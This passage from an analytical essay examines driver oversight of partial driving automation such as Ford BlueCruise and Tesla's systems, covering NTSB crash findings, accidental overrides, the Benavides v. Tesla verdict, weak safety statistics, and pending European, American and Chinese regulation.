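In March 2026 the NTSB concluded that both drivers had been distracted because they relied too heavily on the automation. It recommended that Ford detect repeated short distractions and distinguish between a driver looking at the road and one looking at a phone held in front of the road. It also recommended that BlueCruise operate only when automatic emergency braking is on, and that it limit speeding more tightly.

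Overreliance is partly an inference here, because people also look at screens and drive drunk in cars without automation. To support its conclusion, the NTSB cites several studies in which drivers did more unrelated things, or looked away for longer, when using Level 2 systems than when driving manually. Some of these drivers may have switched the system on because they wanted to do something else, but their monitoring would have been inadequate either way.

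Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" (quoted in Skores, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). The company pointed out that one of the drivers was drunk, and said it would seriously consider the recommendations. Its statement doesn't contradict the main criticism, because Ford designed the cruise control to ignore stationary cars at driving speeds above 65 mph and the eye-tracking camera to accept very short glances.

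Ford had known for years that drivers misunderstood such systems. In 2018 it asked more than 40 people to drive a Cadillac with Super Cruise, a hands-free system from General Motors. A quarter wrongly thought the system would bring the car back if the automatic steering let it leave its lane. 80% failed to notice the first flashing light that signaled them to take control, although they noticed later warnings.

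In 2019 Ford tested its own system on a California highway. More than half of the drivers failed to press the right button to engage the cruise control, and 60% had the same false belief about leaving the lane. When Ford simulated an event that required them to take over, 10% did not respond to the first prompts. According to The Wall Street Journal, which obtained the documents, Ford said that it improved the display and messages before launch, and that almost everyone in its later tests understood the critical features after one drive.

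That is good evidence that a driver can learn the rules quickly, but not that she will still be watching the road after a year. The San Antonio driver had bought his car new and driven it more than 11,000 miles, and the NTSB found that he understood the system. So better instructions probably wouldn't have helped him, though they would have helped a driver who pressed the wrong button.

Ford isn't the only company with this problem. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that a US congressman has asked NHTSA, the road safety regulator, whether Tesla's driver monitoring works. The videos of sleeping drivers can't show how common this is, but they are a good reason to test the monitoring.

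### When the override causes the crash

Drivers can also use a working override when they shouldn't, or without meaning to. The driver of an F-150 pickup that crashed near Toledo, Ohio, said he had tapped the brakes and felt the truck accelerate. His wife, a Ford engineer who was with him, told the company that BlueCruise would not switch off. Ford replied that its data showed the accelerator fully pressed, and that neither BlueCruise nor the cruise control had been active for at least 20 seconds before the crash.

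If Ford's data are right, the override had worked and the driver pressed the wrong pedal, perhaps believing that the automation was still on. But investigators largely depend on manufacturers for such data. In the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes, the NTSB needed Ford's help even to establish that BlueCruise was on.

The word "override" can be similarly unclear, because a driver can override a system without meaning to. Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, reports what the investigators established about the system, which leaves open what the driver intended. If a driver fainted and his foot pushed the accelerator to the floor, the car's log would record an override although he had decided nothing. Sterz and colleagues would say that he lacked self-control, one of their four requirements for effective oversight.

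The car still has to respond to the pedal, and it can't know what the driver meant. One way to set a rule is to weigh the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the driver didn't intend to press the accelerator fully. Suppose, with invented costs, that obeying an unintended press is ten times as harmful as refusing an intended one. The car should then refuse to accelerate when

10*p* > 1 − *p*, so *p* > 1/11 ≈ 9%.

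*p* is probably far below 9% when the road ahead is clear and the driver's eyes are open, and probably far above 9% when there is a wall ahead and the driver's eyes are closed.

A hard limit would be dangerous if the sensors were wrong, for example if it stopped the car from leaving a railway crossing. The designer could instead let the driver confirm the command by lifting her foot and pressing again. An unconscious driver couldn't do that, and someone who had mistaken the accelerator for the brake might notice her error. The extra movement would delay a driver who really needed to accelerate by perhaps a second.

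Japan has taken a narrower approach. From September 2028 it will require new cars with automatic transmission to limit acceleration when a driver presses the accelerator hard from a standstill with an obstacle just ahead. That would prevent many car-park accidents, but not crashes at motorway speed.

### Benavides v. Tesla

An American jury considered a similar partial override in August 2025. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee's foot had been on the accelerator, which stopped the cruise control from braking.

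Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. The jury held him 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was

0.33 × 129 ≈ $43 million.

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, for a total of about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal.

McGee was more to blame than the San Antonio driver in one respect, because his foot had disabled the braking. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had exaggerated what it could do. The verdict is a counterexample to Elish's "moral crumple zone", since the jury found McGee mostly at fault without clearing Tesla, which had designed his task. But the verdict doesn't bind other juries, and it came six years after the crash.

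### Drivers who switch assistance off

Some drivers rely on assistance too much, but others won't use it. In 2016 researchers from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body funded by insurers, checked cars that owners had brought to dealerships for servicing. Front crash prevention was on in 93% of the cars that had it, but systems that warn of or prevent lane drift were on in only 51%. When the institute repeated the check several years later, lane systems were on in 87%.

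Annoyance is a likely reason for the low 2016 figure. A lane system may beep whenever a driver cuts a corner or moves over for a cyclist, while front crash prevention is usually silent. Manufacturers have since replaced many beeps with vibration or gentle steering. Improving an irritating alert therefore seems to work better than telling drivers to tolerate it.

Preventing false alarms can create other dangers, however. If BlueCruise's cruise control often braked for bridges, the car might be hit from behind, which was one of Ford's concerns, and drivers would probably be less willing to use the system. Ford reduced false alarms at high speed by letting the system miss stationary cars. This made it more pleasant to use on an ordinary day but increased the danger to a driver who had stopped watching the road.

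Designers can also make it harder to leave a protective system off. A Mach-E driver can disable automatic emergency braking, but it turns back on when she next starts the car. She can't disable the collision warning.

Leaving a system off is disuse only if the system would have done better than the driver. The IIHS has found that front crash prevention with automatic braking roughly halves the rate of crashes into the vehicle ahead, so turning it off is usually a mistake. The case for using partial automation is much weaker.

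### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

In 2024 the IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, published studies of partial automation on Nissan and BMW cars. They found little evidence that it prevented crashes beyond what emergency braking and similar features already prevented. Nissans with the system crashed less often, but they also did so on slower roads, where drivers were less likely to use it, so the difference may have come from other equipment or from the kind of people who bought those cars. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy calls these systems "convenience features", according to Fox 5 Atlanta's *NTSB scrutinizes Ford BlueCruise after two fatal crashes*.

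Manufacturers are more positive. Ford told The Wall Street Journal that its technology is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention, and that it had enabled more than half a billion miles of travel. Ford's safety claim leaves out the main danger, which is that drivers will not pay attention.

The mileage is weak evidence of safety. Since 2021, Ford has reported three fatal crashes in which it suspected that its automation was engaged. If all three happened during those half a billion miles, the rate is 0.6 per 100 million miles. But with only three crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.8, so the driving could be safer or more dangerous than usual. The count may also be too low. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from investigators.

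Tesla's evidence for European regulators has a different weakness. The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* summarises a Reuters investigation, which found that Tesla compared cars driven by its own professional engineers with those of ordinary owners. The engineers had covered only tens or hundreds of thousands of miles, compared with hundreds of millions for the owners.

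If the engineers drove 300,000 miles without a crash, their true rate could be as high as one crash in 100,000 miles, at 95% confidence. Seven researchers told Reuters that the sample was too small to compare crash rates. Tesla instead counted events such as hard braking and use of the horn. Some of the researchers considered these poor measures of danger, and Tesla said in small print that the results were not "causal estimates". Even a perfect measure would not separate the software's effect from the engineers' skill.

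A fair test would switch the system on or off at random for ordinary owners, then compare all their crashes, including those just after a driver had taken over. If a manufacturer counted only crashes with the system still engaged, it would leave out those in which the driver grabbed the wheel one second before impact, and the system's record would look better than it should.

### Europe's vote

UN Regulation 171 covers driver-assistance systems that a driver has to supervise constantly. The Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's system under this regulation in April 2026, and about a dozen European countries had followed by late November. In Europe, Tesla now calls the system Tesla Assisted Driving because regulators were concerned about the old name.

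The new name may help drivers understand their role. Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026) reports that two-thirds of more than 1,000 transport specialists surveyed thought advertising overstated what assistance systems can do. A brake manufacturer paid for the survey, which measured opinions, not crashes.

Approval throughout the EU needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population. Officials discussed the system twice without voting. The European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December, gives 15 December as a possible date for the vote. A rejection could also cancel the national approvals, according to *EU verschiebt Beratungen über Zulassung von Teslas Fahrassistenzsystem* (2026).

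Germany's transport minister supports EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*). France and Sweden have raised objections, and the safety council wants regulators to reject the system because it lets drivers exceed speed limits (Bhattacharjee, *Tesla Faces Crucial Dec. 15 EU Vote on Self-Driving Tech*). A Swedish agency would accept the system if Tesla removed that feature. The Philadelphia crash supports the objection to speeding, because a driver who lets the car speed has less time to override it.

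The Dutch authority sealed its safety review at Tesla's request, according to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026), so outsiders can't easily check the original approval. Other governments can examine the system, but drivers and independent researchers have to rely on the authority's conclusion.

### American and Chinese rules

The United States has no federal performance standard for driver monitoring. Since July 2026, the EU has required all new cars to have a system that warns distracted drivers. The NTSB wants NHTSA to require similar monitoring, along with records of what the automation was doing before a crash. Shepardson of Reuters reported that NHTSA had three open investigations into BlueCruise in March 2026. The agency is also investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving. A new American standard for automatic emergency braking covers situations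 like those in the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes, so it may do more than better monitoring to prevent similar ones.

In September 2025, six months after the Xiaomi crash, China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems. It would require cars to check that drivers have their hands on the wheel and are watching the road. Claims Journal reported in July 2026 that Chinese regulators were still considering tighter oversight.

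A compulsory check that drivers have their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road would help with inattention. It would have helped the Xiaomi driver less in the last seconds, after the car had given its warning and when there was hardly any road left. A standard would also need to test how early the car detects a blocked lane.

### Keeping the driver responsible or making the car stop itself

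Level 2 rules keep the driver responsible for everything the car fails to detect. The best argument for this is that she can recognise hazards the designers didn't foresee and act without waiting for a request. The arrangement also lets manufacturers sell useful systems that can't yet cope with every road. But it requires her to do the kind of monitoring that people do badly, as vigilance research has found since well before these cars existed.

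The alternative is to require the car to detect its own limits, alert the driver early and stop safely if nobody responds. Regulation 157 takes this approach at Level 3. In most cases the driver has at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins its emergency stop. That is more than twice the median takeover time in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator study, but their slowest driver took 25.7 seconds. Any fixed warning period will be too short for some drivers, so the car has to be able to stop safely without them.

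The safety of a stop depends on where the car stops. Popa describes two crashes in October 2025, in Florida and Arizona, in which Teslas with driver assistance engaged had stopped in live freeway lanes. Other vehicles hit them from behind, and both Tesla drivers died. Tesla redacted its account of why the cars stopped, so these may not have been deliberate safety stops, but the crashes show the danger of stopping in a live lane.

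BlueCruise has the same weakness. If a driver ignores every alert, a Mach-E slows to about 6 mph when it can detect the lane markings and the lane ahead is clear. If it can't detect the markings, it stops completely. Another Mach-E coming up behind it at more than 65 mph might ignore it as a stationary object. A rule that requires a safe stop should therefore require the car to reach the hard shoulder or an exit where it can, though this is much harder to engineer than braking in a straight line.

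A stopping rule alone would not have saved the Honda's driver either. In Philadelphia, the Ford's sensors identified the stationary car only 0.4 seconds before impact, when it was about 13 metres away. Until then, the Ford had no reason to ask for help or to stop. The other half of the Level 3 approach, which makes the manufacturer responsible for detecting a stationary car, would have helped.

Regulators can take different approaches at different speeds. The NTSB recommends that the US Department of Transportation issue guidelines that include maximum speeds based on what each system can do. A manufacturer could then offer hands-free driving only at speeds where the car can reliably brake for a stopped vehicle, and require the driver's hands and full attention at higher speeds. At 65 mph, the San Antonio car's cruise control could at least have responded to the Honda if the sensors had detected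 it. Under the earlier assumptions, a driver at that speed who began to react 3.6 seconds before impact would have stopped just in time.
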